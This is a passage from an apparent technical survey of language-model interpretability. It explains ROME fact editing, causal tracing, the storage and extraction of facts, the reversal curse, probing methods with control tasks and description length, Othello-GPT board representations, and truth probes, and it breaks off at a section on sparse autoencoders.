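2. It searches for an output vector, *v*\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" when asked where the Space Needle is. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that it remains a landmark.
3. It changes the grid so that *k*\* now produces *v*\*:

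*W*_new = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

Multiplying *W*_new by *k*\* cancels the denominator of Λ and leaves *Wk*\* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*), which equals *v*\*. The matrix *C* summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Including *C* in the update keeps the total change to the outputs for those keys as small as possible.

The formula also shows where side effects come from. If we ignore *C* and suppose that *k*\* has length 1, the edit adds (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) times the overlap between *k* and *k*\* to the output for any other key *k*. A key at right angles to *k*\* has zero overlap, so its output stays the same. But if the key for another tower has an overlap of 0.6, its output receives 60% of the change meant for the Space Needle.

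Meng and colleagues measured such effects with CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements for researchers to insert into models. In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, they compared ROME with ordinary fine-tuning, which means further training on the new statement:

| Test | Before editing | Fine-tuning | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer is more likely than the old one | 22.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
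| The same, with the question rephrased | 24.7% | 87.9% | 96.4% |
| Similar subjects keep their correct answer | 78.1% | 40.4% | 75.4% |

Both methods inserted the statement, but fine-tuning damaged what the model knew about similar subjects far more.

ROME's edits still had problems. When ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, a detail nobody had supplied. Volunteers found text from ROME-edited models more consistent with the inserted facts, but somewhat less fluent, than text from models edited with a restricted form of fine-tuning. Edits also work in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is" doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so a full correction takes two edits.

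An edit of this kind is easier to find than a fact the network learned in training. Every row of the matrix that ROME adds is a multiple of the same vector, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how this pattern can reveal the edited layer.

### Why a successful edit doesn't locate a fact

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model, could already complete correctly. For each fact, the paper measured the tracing effect at several layers, then how well ROME could insert a false answer at each.

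The two measurements were almost unrelated. At layer 6, where people usually apply ROME to this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

The 94.7% needs careful interpretation because ROME achieved over 96% of the possible change, on average, at every layer tested except the last. Much of the variation therefore probably comes from the last layer's poor results, and there was little difference among the other layers for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored rephrased questions and similar subjects, and when they erased or strengthened facts instead of replacing them. Across all these tasks and four editing methods, tracing accounted for at most another 3.2% of the variation.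 It helped most when the task was to make the model answer correctly despite noise in the subject's name, which is the task most like tracing.

Meng and colleagues found that edits worked best in the same middle layers where tracing located facts. This relationship appeared in averages over many facts, but it disappears for individual facts. Tracing located many of GPT-J's facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, although edits to layers 4 to 9 could change them.

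Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override information from other layers. In the toy example, the stream is (3, 1) after the layer that favours "Paris". If an edit makes a later layer add (0, −2), the stream returns to (3, −1) and the model answers "France", even though the weights that supplied "Paris" haven't changed. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can control the answer, but not that it held the fact.

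Later work has kept the method and much of the general picture but has weakened the idea that each fact is stored in one place. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) repeated causal tracing on a two-layer toy model and found a larger role for the first feed-forward block, in line with the earlier results. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that tracing tends to identify areas related to a fact's subject, such as the Space Needle, rather than to the whole fact. The finding by Hochman and colleagues that most facts have several sufficient sets of layers also weakens the idea of a single location. People can also edit facts without tracing them first. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, applied ROME at the default layer of a software package.

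The memory doesn't have to be a feed-forward block either. ROME relies on the fact that any weight matrix can act as a store of keys and values, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to several matrices in Mamba, which isn't a transformer.

### How many facts fit in a model

The facts in an ordinary language model are hard to count because nobody can separate them all out from its training text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models* Part 3.3, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on biographies of invented people. One of these people, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, studied communications at MIT, and worked for Meta in Menlo Park.

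Because a program picked these details at random, their information content is easy to calculate. There are 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possible birth dates, so specifying one takes log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16 bits. Choosing one of the 200 birth cities takes 7.6 bits, one of the 300 universities 8.2, one of the 100 majors 6.6 and one of the 263 employers 8.0. The city of work adds nothing because the employer determines it. The pronoun adds one more bit, so a biography contains about 48 bits, not counting the name.

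Allen-Zhu and Li used how accurately a model predicted the biographies to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. With enough training, models of many shapes and sizes reached about 2 bits per parameter (one trained number). At that rate, one person's details take the equivalent of 24 parameters.

At an estimated 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 16 billion bits of knowledge, or 2 gigabytes. The model's file would be 16 gigabytes at the common precision of 16 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

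The estimate depends heavily on training conditions, however:

| Condition | Bits per parameter | Total for 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Only biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 2 GB |
| The same, then rounded to 8 bits per parameter | 2 | 2 GB |
| The same, then rounded to 4 bits per parameter | 0.7 | 0.7 GB |
| Only biographies, each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 1 GB |
| 100 times, with seven-eighths of the training text useless | 0.05 | 0.05 GB |
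| The same, with a marker in front of the useful text | 0.5 | 0.5 GB |

The totals are also extrapolations, since the largest models in these experiments had about a billion parameters. For facts seen 100 times, models built like the widely used Llama and Mistral families stored about 1.3 times less than models built like GPT-2. Ordinary web text also contains much that isn't worth remembering, so 2 gigabytes is better read as what an 8-billion-parameter model could hold under ideal conditions.

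Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models without feed-forward blocks. When each fact appeared 1,000 times, these models too stored nearly 2 bits per parameter. Attention weights and token vectors can evidently store facts when a model has no feed-forward blocks, which is another reason not to equate a network's factual memory with those blocks.

### Stored facts that questions can't reach

Earlier in the series, in *Physics of Language Models* Part 3.1, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) asked whether a model that has memorised the biographies can answer questions about them. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on 100,000 biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested it on questions about the other half, whose biographies it had also read.

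When each person had one biography, the model could recite the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each detail with over 99% accuracy. It also learned to answer the questions in its fine-tuning set, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A model more than five times larger, which went through the data 1,350 times, also failed.

Varied text made most of the difference:

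| Biographies in training | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One biography per person, always in the same order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, always in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li explained why using a probe, a nearly linear predictor trained to read a person's employer from the model's activations as it processed the biography. In the model trained on one biography per person, the probe was right about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, when its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. In the model trained on five reworded and reordered biographies per person, the probe was almost always right as soon as the model had read the person's name.

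The first model had probably learned to predict each fact from the whole passage before it. It could produce "Meta Platforms" after reading Anya's name, birth date, city, university and major, but not from her name alone, which is all a question supplies. It did better on birth dates, with 33% accuracy, because the birth date came straight after the name in every biography. When the order of the facts varied, only the name reliably came before the employer, so the model had to connect the two directly.

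This case differs from *hidden knowledge*, in which measurements inside a model detect a fact that its answers don't show. In the single-biography model, the probe couldn't find most details from the name either. The information was in the weights but would appear in the activations only if the prompt recreated enough of the original text.

The estimate of 2 bits per parameter also counts such facts, so measuring how much a model has stored doesn't show how much of it the model can use to answer questions. Allen-Zhu and Li measured similar capacities with biographies that had one fixed wording and randomly ordered sentences. In the question-answering experiment, a model trained on that kind of text answered only 4.4% of questions correctly.

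Two other changes to the training helped. When the questions were mixed in with the biographies from the start, a model answered 86.6% of the test questions even with one biography per person. And when some people had several varied biographies, the model answered more questions about people who had only one. Varied text about famous people may therefore help a model learn to link facts to names in general. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts the same biographies and also treats varied text as crucial to learning a fact rather than memorizing a passage.

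### Comparing facts and writing them down

A model may be able to state a fact without being able to use it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models* Part 3.2, began with models that could give almost everyone's birth date and major. They fine-tuned these models on questions that need one more step, such as whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. They again tested the models on people who hadn't appeared in the fine-tuning questions.

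The model had to sort only twelve months into two groups, but after training on examples from 10,000 people, its accuracy was just 75.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Comparing majors was much harder. Each of the 100 majors had an arbitrary rank, and the model had to identify which of two people had the higher-ranked one. After 50,000 training examples, it was right 53.9% of the time, barely better than guessing.

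When the model first wrote down the relevant facts, here the two majors, its accuracy on the comparison rose to 99.6%. But models that had been trained to write the facts down did little better when they had to answer directly. The written words seem to do something that the model's internal processing doesn't, probably because the model can read them back and start again from the first layer.

A model that can recall a whole fact may fail to recall part of it. For example, a model that correctly gave a birth date as "October 2, 1996" could fail when asked only for the year. In the training text, the year always followed the month and day, and the model apparently needed to write those first.

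These experiments help separate errors of recall from errors of reasoning. In the even-month task with 10,000 examples, the model wrote the correct month 91.0% of the time. If it always used a correct month properly and guessed after a wrong one, its accuracy would be 91.0% + 9.0% × 50% = 95.5%. Its actual accuracy was 94.2%, so most of its mistakes came from recalling the wrong month. When the model answered without first writing the month, most of its mistakes must have come from using the month incorrectly, because it could state nearly everyone's month.

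Commercial models had similar trouble. In one test, GPT-4 could give celebrities' birth dates 99% of the time. When it had to say directly which of two celebrities was born earlier, it was right 71.1% of the time for those born between 1900 and 1950 and 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910. Writing out the dates first fixed this in the examples Allen-Zhu and Li show. This helps a model use facts it can already retrieve, but it wouldn't obviously help the model trained on single biographies, which couldn't produce the employer from a name.

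### The reversal curse

Training a language model on "A is B" doesn't teach it "B is A", a failure that Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named in *The Reversal Curse*. A database, by contrast, can find France from Paris as easily as Paris from France. In their main test, as described in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When given the description and asked for the name, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

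Allen-Zhu and Li found the same in Part 3.2, with models they trained from scratch. Given all of a person's details, the models almost never produced even the first name. Varying the biographies didn't help, and neither did training on reversed questions about half of the people. Accuracy improved only when the training text put some of the details before the name, which meant the model no longer had to reverse anything.

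The limitation affects facts stored in the weights. If the sentence about Daphne Barrington is in the prompt, attention heads at a later position can draw on both her name and the film's title. A fact in the weights is more like one of Geva's memories, in which a key retrieves a value. ROME's one-way edits fit this description.

Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the reversal curse to left-to-right training. A model that learns to predict each token from the preceding ones is trained to produce Anya's birth date from her name, but not her name from her birth date. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports the view that the training task matters. GLM, a model that learns partly by filling gaps in text, reached about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. A modified form of fine-tuning then raised Llama's score by about 70 points. But filling gaps isn't enough by itself.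 In Part 3.1, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models like BERT, which also learn this way, struggled to extract most facts even in the forward direction.

Training on more text won't necessarily solve the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point to Zipf's law, the tendency for a few items to be very common and most to be rare. However much text a model is trained on, many of the rare facts in it will appear in only one order. They propose training on each text both forwards and backwards while keeping names intact, so that the training data also includes strings like "October 2, 1996 on born was Anya Briar Forger". Models trained this way did far better on reversal tasks.

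In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests of commercial models, GPT-4, when given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, could produce the next one 65.9% of the time but the previous one only 0.8% of the time. It did better with the Bible because it could write down the verse number, subtract one, and recall the verse with that number. The numbers work as an index because they appear both before and after verses in text on the web.

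Their latest checks, on GPT-4 and Llama-3 in May 2024, still found failures in both comparison and reversal. Those results don't show how models from 2025 and 2026 behave. Gao and colleagues list one-way recall among the drawbacks of keeping knowledge in weights, but they cite earlier studies rather than a new test. Newer models often write at length before they answer, which should help with comparisons. For a reversed question, a model could also list likely candidates and check each one in the forward direction, but this works only if the right name is on the list. If a new model answers a reversed question correctly, the reason may be that its training text contained the fact in that order. To show that the limitation is gone, researchers would need another experiment like the one with the biographies, in which they know all of the model's training text.

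## Reading knowledge from activations with probes

Allen-Zhu and Li used a probe to find out when a model had linked a person's name to an employer. Probes take little compute and work on almost any network, so they have become a standard tool. But an accurate probe can be misleading, because it may have learned to compute the property on its own or may be detecting information that the network never uses.

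### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model distinguishes nouns from verbs. The word "love" is a verb in "They love music" and a noun in "Their love of music", so the model would have to take context into account. The researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the property, here whether a word is a noun or a verb.
2. Collect sentences in which people have labelled the words.
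3. Run the model on the sentences and save its activations at each word after one layer. The model's weights stay the same throughout.
4. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the labels from the activations.
5. Test the classifier on sentences that it didn't see in step 4.

For two labels, the classifier is the same kind of linear predictor as in the coin-toss example:

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

*p* = 1/(1 + e^−*s*)

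Here *h* is the vector of activations, *w* holds the multipliers, *b* is the constant, and *p* is the probability that the word is a verb. Training looks for the *w* and *b* that give the smallest average loss over *n* words:

loss = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*yᵢ* | *hᵢ*)

where *yᵢ* is the correct label for word *i*. If *h* = (3, 1), *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −1, the score is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 and the probability of a verb is 98.2%. With natural logarithms, this word adds 0.02 to the sum if it is a verb and 4.02 if it is a noun. When there are more than two labels, the probe computes a score for each and applies the softmax.

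If the loss uses base-2 logarithms, its average over the test sentences estimates H_V(Y | X) from the definition of usable information, where V contains only linear predictors. The probe also gives a direction, *w*. Moving the activations along *w* raises the probe's probability for "verb", and researchers can later use this direction to change what the network represents.

### When the probe learns the task itself

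The main objection to probing is that a high score may reflect the probe's abilities rather than the network's. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. For example, it could memorise that "table" is usually a noun, using the activations only to identify the word.

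Their remedy is a control task. They give each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word appears, so "table" might count as an adverb in every sentence. The model can't have learned these labels from ordinary text, and the probe has to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is the difference between its two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

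The following numbers are invented to show how the comparison works:

| Probe (invented numbers) | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 90% | 55% | 35 points |
| Nonlinear | 93% | 91% | 2 points |

The nonlinear probe is more accurate, but it does almost as well on random labels that have nothing to do with grammar. Its 93% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the network represents parts of speech. The linear probe fails to memorise many of the random labels, so its 90% accuracy probably depends more on what the network represents.

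Hewitt and Liang's actual results for ELMo, a language model from 2018, followed the same pattern. With 45 parts of speech to choose from, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real labels and 71.2% on random ones. A nonlinear probe with 1,000 intermediate units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Cutting the intermediate units to ten lowered its score on random labels to 80.6% but hardly affected its score on real ones. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit probes, didn't reliably help.

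Selectivity can also change which layer seems to encode a property best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 points) than on the first (26.0). The probe may have scored well on the first layer partly because words are easier to identify from that layer's activations.

Researchers now adapt the control to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether inserting an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. A probe's score is the probability that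 it ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing scores 0.5. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the original control task gives "love" the same label in every sentence, while in real text the word can be a noun or a verb. The best way to solve the control task is pure memorisation, so it doesn't closely resemble the task it is supposed to check.

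In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), selectivity gave the wrong ranking. The paper's new probe scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Ranking probes by selectivity assumes that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe. But a probe can memorise a label for each word only if the activations identify the word, so the network contributes to that success too. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show that a network lacks a property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, treats low selectivity as a sign that researchers can't tell why the probe succeeded.

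### Measuring the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a trained probe, sending a label to which the probe assigns probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. But Bob doesn't start with the trained probe, so the total must include the bits needed to provide it.

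In the method called online coding, Alice sends the labels in *S* blocks. After each block, both of them train the same probe on all the labels sent so far, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. The total is:

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *pᵢ*(block *i* + 1), for *i* from 1 to *S* − 1

Here *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first block, *K* is the number of possible labels, and *pᵢ* is the probability that the probe trained on the first *i* blocks gives to the labels in the next block.

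Suppose there are 1,000 labels of two kinds and Alice sends them in blocks of 100 and 900. The first block takes 100 bits. If the property follows a simple pattern in the activations, a probe trained on those 100 examples might give each remaining label a probability of 0.9. The other 900 labels would then take 0.152 bits each, bringing the total for both blocks to about 237 bits. If the labels are random, the first 100 examples don't help predict the rest, and the total is 1,000 bits.

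The second method, variational coding, adds the cost of describing the probe's weights to the cost of the labels. Voita and Titov used both on ELMo, with these results for variational coding:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Length, real labels | Length, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163,000 bits | 267,000 bits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85,000 bits | 470,000 bits |
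| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103,000 bits | 612,000 bits |

At layer 0, the probe predicts the random labels more accurately than the real ones. The random labels nevertheless have a longer description length, because the probe needs a much more complicated rule for them. At layer 1, the accuracies are less than six points apart, but the random labels take more than five times as many bits as the real ones. Online coding gave similar results, and description length, unlike accuracy, stayed stable across ten probe designs.

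Kirsh measures how explicit information is by how much work it takes to extract, while Voita and Titov measure how hard it is to learn to extract it. The two measures can differ, because a trained probe can read a property in one step even if training it took many examples.

### Information that the network never uses

A probe can pass all these tests even if the information it reads has no effect on the network's output. For example, a linear probe could perfectly read the first number in the earlier toy stream, even though that number had no effect on the choice between "France" and "Paris".

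Researchers have to intervene on a network's activations to find out whether it uses a property that a probe reads from them. Amnesic probing removes the property and measures how the network's behaviour changes. Other experiments change the property's value and check whether the output changes to match. *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (Schut, 2025) therefore treats finding a concept and verifying that it influences behaviour as separate stages of interpretability.

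Replacing the value is the more demanding test if researchers can work out in advance exactly what the new output should be. They seldom can for ordinary language, but they can for a board game because the rules determine the correct output.

### The board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so a single move can alter squares far from the new disc.

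Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received only lists of squares, such as "D3, E3", and learned to predict the next one without being given the rules or told that there was a board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When the researchers trained it without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, the rate was still only 0.02%, so the model can't simply have memorised games.

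The researchers then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4%, not much lower than the 26.7% they had on an untrained network with random weights. Nonlinear probes got the error rate down to 1.7% on the trained network, compared with about 25% on the untrained one.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that the nonlinear probe, rather than the model, may have computed the board state. The probe's poor results on the untrained network are evidence against this, but they don't rule it out, because training might have arranged information about past moves in a way that made the board state easier for the probe to compute.

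Editing the board gives better evidence. Li, Hopkins and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activations at the latest move until the probe's output for that square changed to a different state. They repeated the adjustment after each later layer, because those layers otherwise tended to restore the original board. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed as errors. Editing reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on 1,000 boards that could occur in a real game, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on another 1,000 that no legal game could produce. The model can't have seen the impossible boards in training, so memorised positions don't explain the result.

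At that point the representation of the board seemed to be nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the earlier linear probes had been looking for the wrong property. They labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. The best accuracy at any layer was:

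| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The difference arises for the same reason that linear predictors fail on two coin tosses. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is about to move, or if it is "yours" and White is about to move. Computing a disc's colour from "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is therefore requires an exclusive-or, which a linear probe can't compute. The nonlinear probe could, so its success was partly due to the probe's own computation, even though the model did represent the board.

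The new probes also made editing simpler, since adding a direction once at each layer worked about as well as the earlier repeated adjustments. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the current player's, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction to the residual stream at every layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without editing. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02.

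Linear directions also helped the researchers trace how the model computes part of the board. A probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention block and 98.9% after it. The attention heads copy information about which squares the players have already used, and in Othello those squares stay occupied for the rest of the game.

Restricting probes to linear ones is therefore useful, but only when they look for the right property. Nanda and colleagues describe a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. Someone looking for distance would call this representation nonlinear, but someone thinking of Newton's law of gravity, which uses the squared distance, might find that quantity more natural and call the representation linear.

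Even the right directions may leave out structure. Ordinary linear probes need 192 separate directions, one for each combination of a square and its state, and don't record which directions concern the same square. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained a probe with one vector for each square, one for each state, and a rule for combining them. It reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304, and edits made with it left almost no errors. They also recovered the ordinary probes from it, which suggests that the separate directions are projections of a more organised representation.

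The model's moves depend on more than its representation of the board, however. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the usual account, in which the model updates the board and then uses it to find legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the right moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board did. Editing the board representation still worked in this part of the game, leaving 0.11 errors instead of 1.99. The model probably has a simpler method for crowded boards and uses it alongside the general one.

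How consistently a model uses a board may also depend on its training. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites work by Vafa and colleagues on a version trained on games from human championships, which could predict a move after one sequence but reject it after another that led to the same board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues read the board from their own championship-trained model with an error rate of 9.4%. A probe can thus recover much of the board from a model that doesn't consistently use it to determine which moves are legal.

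### When reading and editing disagree

Researchers could both read and edit the board in Othello-GPT, but accurate reading does not guarantee effective editing. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained the same kind of transformer on several versions of Othello. One version let players put a disc next to any disc of their own colour, another stopped trapped discs from changing colour, and a third did both. Probes could read the board well in every version, but each simplification of the rules made editing less effective, even in a version where the model still had to track the full board to predict the next move.

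When an edit along a probe's direction fails, the information may still be in the model in another form. Brodjian and colleagues also trained a model to predict what an observer would see as two discs moved around a small two-dimensional world. Probes could read the discs' positions, but changing the activations along the probes' directions didn't move the discs in the model's predictions. The researchers then trained a separate map from positions to activations and replaced the model's activations at one layer with the map's output. This time the predictions followed the new positions. The model seems to have worked with something closer to a picture of the next frame than a list of coordinates.

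Depth also affects whether edits work. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that an Othello model with only one layer and one attention head chose legal moves about 95% of the time. Probes on its layer were about as accurate as probes on the first layer of larger models. But Brodjian and colleagues note that edits could be ineffective in such shallow models, and in the late layers of deeper ones, even where probes read the board accurately. By a late layer, the network may already have computed most of what it needs to choose a move.

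Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, avoid using a probe to define the edit because a trained probe may not match how the model itself arrives at its predictions. Their method adjusts the activations directly so that the model's own output favours one continuation over another, and they report that it is more reliable than earlier methods on two language models. This is useful for control, but it is a weaker test, because if researchers search for activations that produce a certain word, that word's appearance isn't independent evidence that they have found the property they had in mind.

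### Probes for truth

A probe that could detect whether a model represents a statement as true would be valuable to anyone who can't check the statement directly. But labels for training this probe are harder to find than labels for Othello, where a program can calculate the state of every square, because no program can label arbitrary statements as true or false.

In a small enough world, probes can read from a model's activations which statements are true. Li and colleagues, who edited BART's and T5's representations of beakers, also trained probes to read whether statements about each beaker were true. Probes on T5's activations gave a completely correct description of 75.5% of the beakers, compared with 64.9% for an untrained network and 62.7% for assuming that nothing had changed. They got all the beakers in a text right only 14.3% of the time. The probes did better on a text adventure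 game in which the player didn't yet know some of the facts, with 96.9% for individual objects and pairs of objects. These results concern what is true in a story, and a model could track that accurately while being wrong about the world.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". It then looks for a direction in the model's activations that gives the two statements opposite truth values. If the probe gives them probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true, the loss for the pair is:

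loss = (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from satisfying the first by always outputting 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. If the probe assigns both statements high probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the loss rises to 1.13.

No term in this formula represents truth, so swapping "true" and "false" throughout, which turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.1 and 0.9, doesn't change the loss. A person must still decide which end of the direction means "true".

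Many other properties also change when "Yes" becomes "No". The most obvious is the word itself, and the method removes that difference before searching. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent remaining difference may still not be the model's knowledge, a problem that *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) also raises. For example, if each question comes with a note of what a particular teacher believes, whether the teacher would agree also changes between the two statements, so the search could find the teacher's opinion and achieve a very low loss.

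*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, by Levinstein and Herrmann, raised empirical and conceptual objections. Labeling the training statements doesn't remove the conceptual problem, because a probe can still learn something that correlates with truth instead of truth itself. For example, a probe trained on simple statements such as "Paris is in France" might learn to detect words that often occur together. It would then score well on similar test statements but also accept "Paris is not in France". To tell the two apart, researchers need test statements where the correlate and truth disagree, so they have to think of the correlate first.

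Othello offers a limited version of the same problem in which every answer is known. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes that separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three kinds of illegal move: those onto an occupied square, those that trap nothing, and those that only the other player could make. They then tried to detect illegal moves without labelled violations, by measuring how far the activations shift from one move to the next and comparing this with ordinary legal games. This method scored 0.68, where guessing scores 0.5, and 0.75 when they first rewrote the activations with the best of eight sparse autoencoders, so detection without labels was far from reliable even in this small setting. They also leave open whether the legality that their probes read affects the model's choice of moves.

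### Explicit to whom?

A successful probe makes knowledge explicit to whoever has it. Anyone with the directions for "mine" and "yours" can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations with a single multiplication per square. The edits show that this information is also available to the model's later layers, which use it to choose moves.

But Othello-GPT has only one task, so these experiments can't show whether a different process in the same network could use its representation of the board. The model also couldn't describe the board, because its vocabulary consists only of 60 squares. A language model has the words to report what it represents and many tasks in which it might use that information, but a probe that reads a fact from its activations doesn't establish that the model can report the fact or use it in those tasks.

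## Splitting activations and weights into interpretable parts

A probe can only test for a property that a researcher has already thought of. The first probes on Othello-GPT tested for black and white discs when the model tracked "mine" and "yours", and nobody could list in advance everything a language model tracks. Since 2023, many researchers have therefore tried to split activations into meaningful parts without labels and name the parts afterwards. More recently, they have also tried to split the weights. Both approaches have found many parts that people can understand, but in comparisons on practical tasks, simpler tools have usually outperformed the activation methods.

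### More features than dimensions

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes single neurons hard to use as interpretable parts. The leading explanation is superposition, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in activation space that stands for one property. Under this hypothesis, the network fits in the extra features by using directions that are not all at right angles to each other.

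Three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

*f*₁ = (1, 0), *f*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), *f*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose only the second feature is active, with a strength of 2, so the activation is (−1, 1.73). To read the features, we take the dot product of the activation with each direction, multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. This gives −1, 2 and −1. Replacing the negative numbers with zero leaves 0, 2 and 0, which are the correct strengths of the three features.

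The scheme fails when features are active together. If the first and second both have a strength of 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both active features appear at half their strength. If the first has a strength of 2 and the second a strength of 1, their dot products are 1.5 and 0, so the second feature appears inactive. If all three have a strength of 1, they cancel out and the activation is zero.

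Superposition therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. If each of the three features were active in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs with any active feature would have more than one. If each were active in half of all inputs, the figure would be 57%. Many properties of text are rare enough for superposition to work well. For example, few sentences are about Othello, and hardly any are about both Othello and cooking. A space with thousands of dimensions also has room for many directions that are almost at right angles to one another, so two features interfere much less than they do in two dimensions.

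The example also shows why neurons are hard to read. The first number in the activation is 1 when the first feature is active at strength 1, and −0.5 when either of the others is, so it responds to all three. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) attributes this mixing to fitting many concepts into relatively few dimensions.

### Sparse autoencoders

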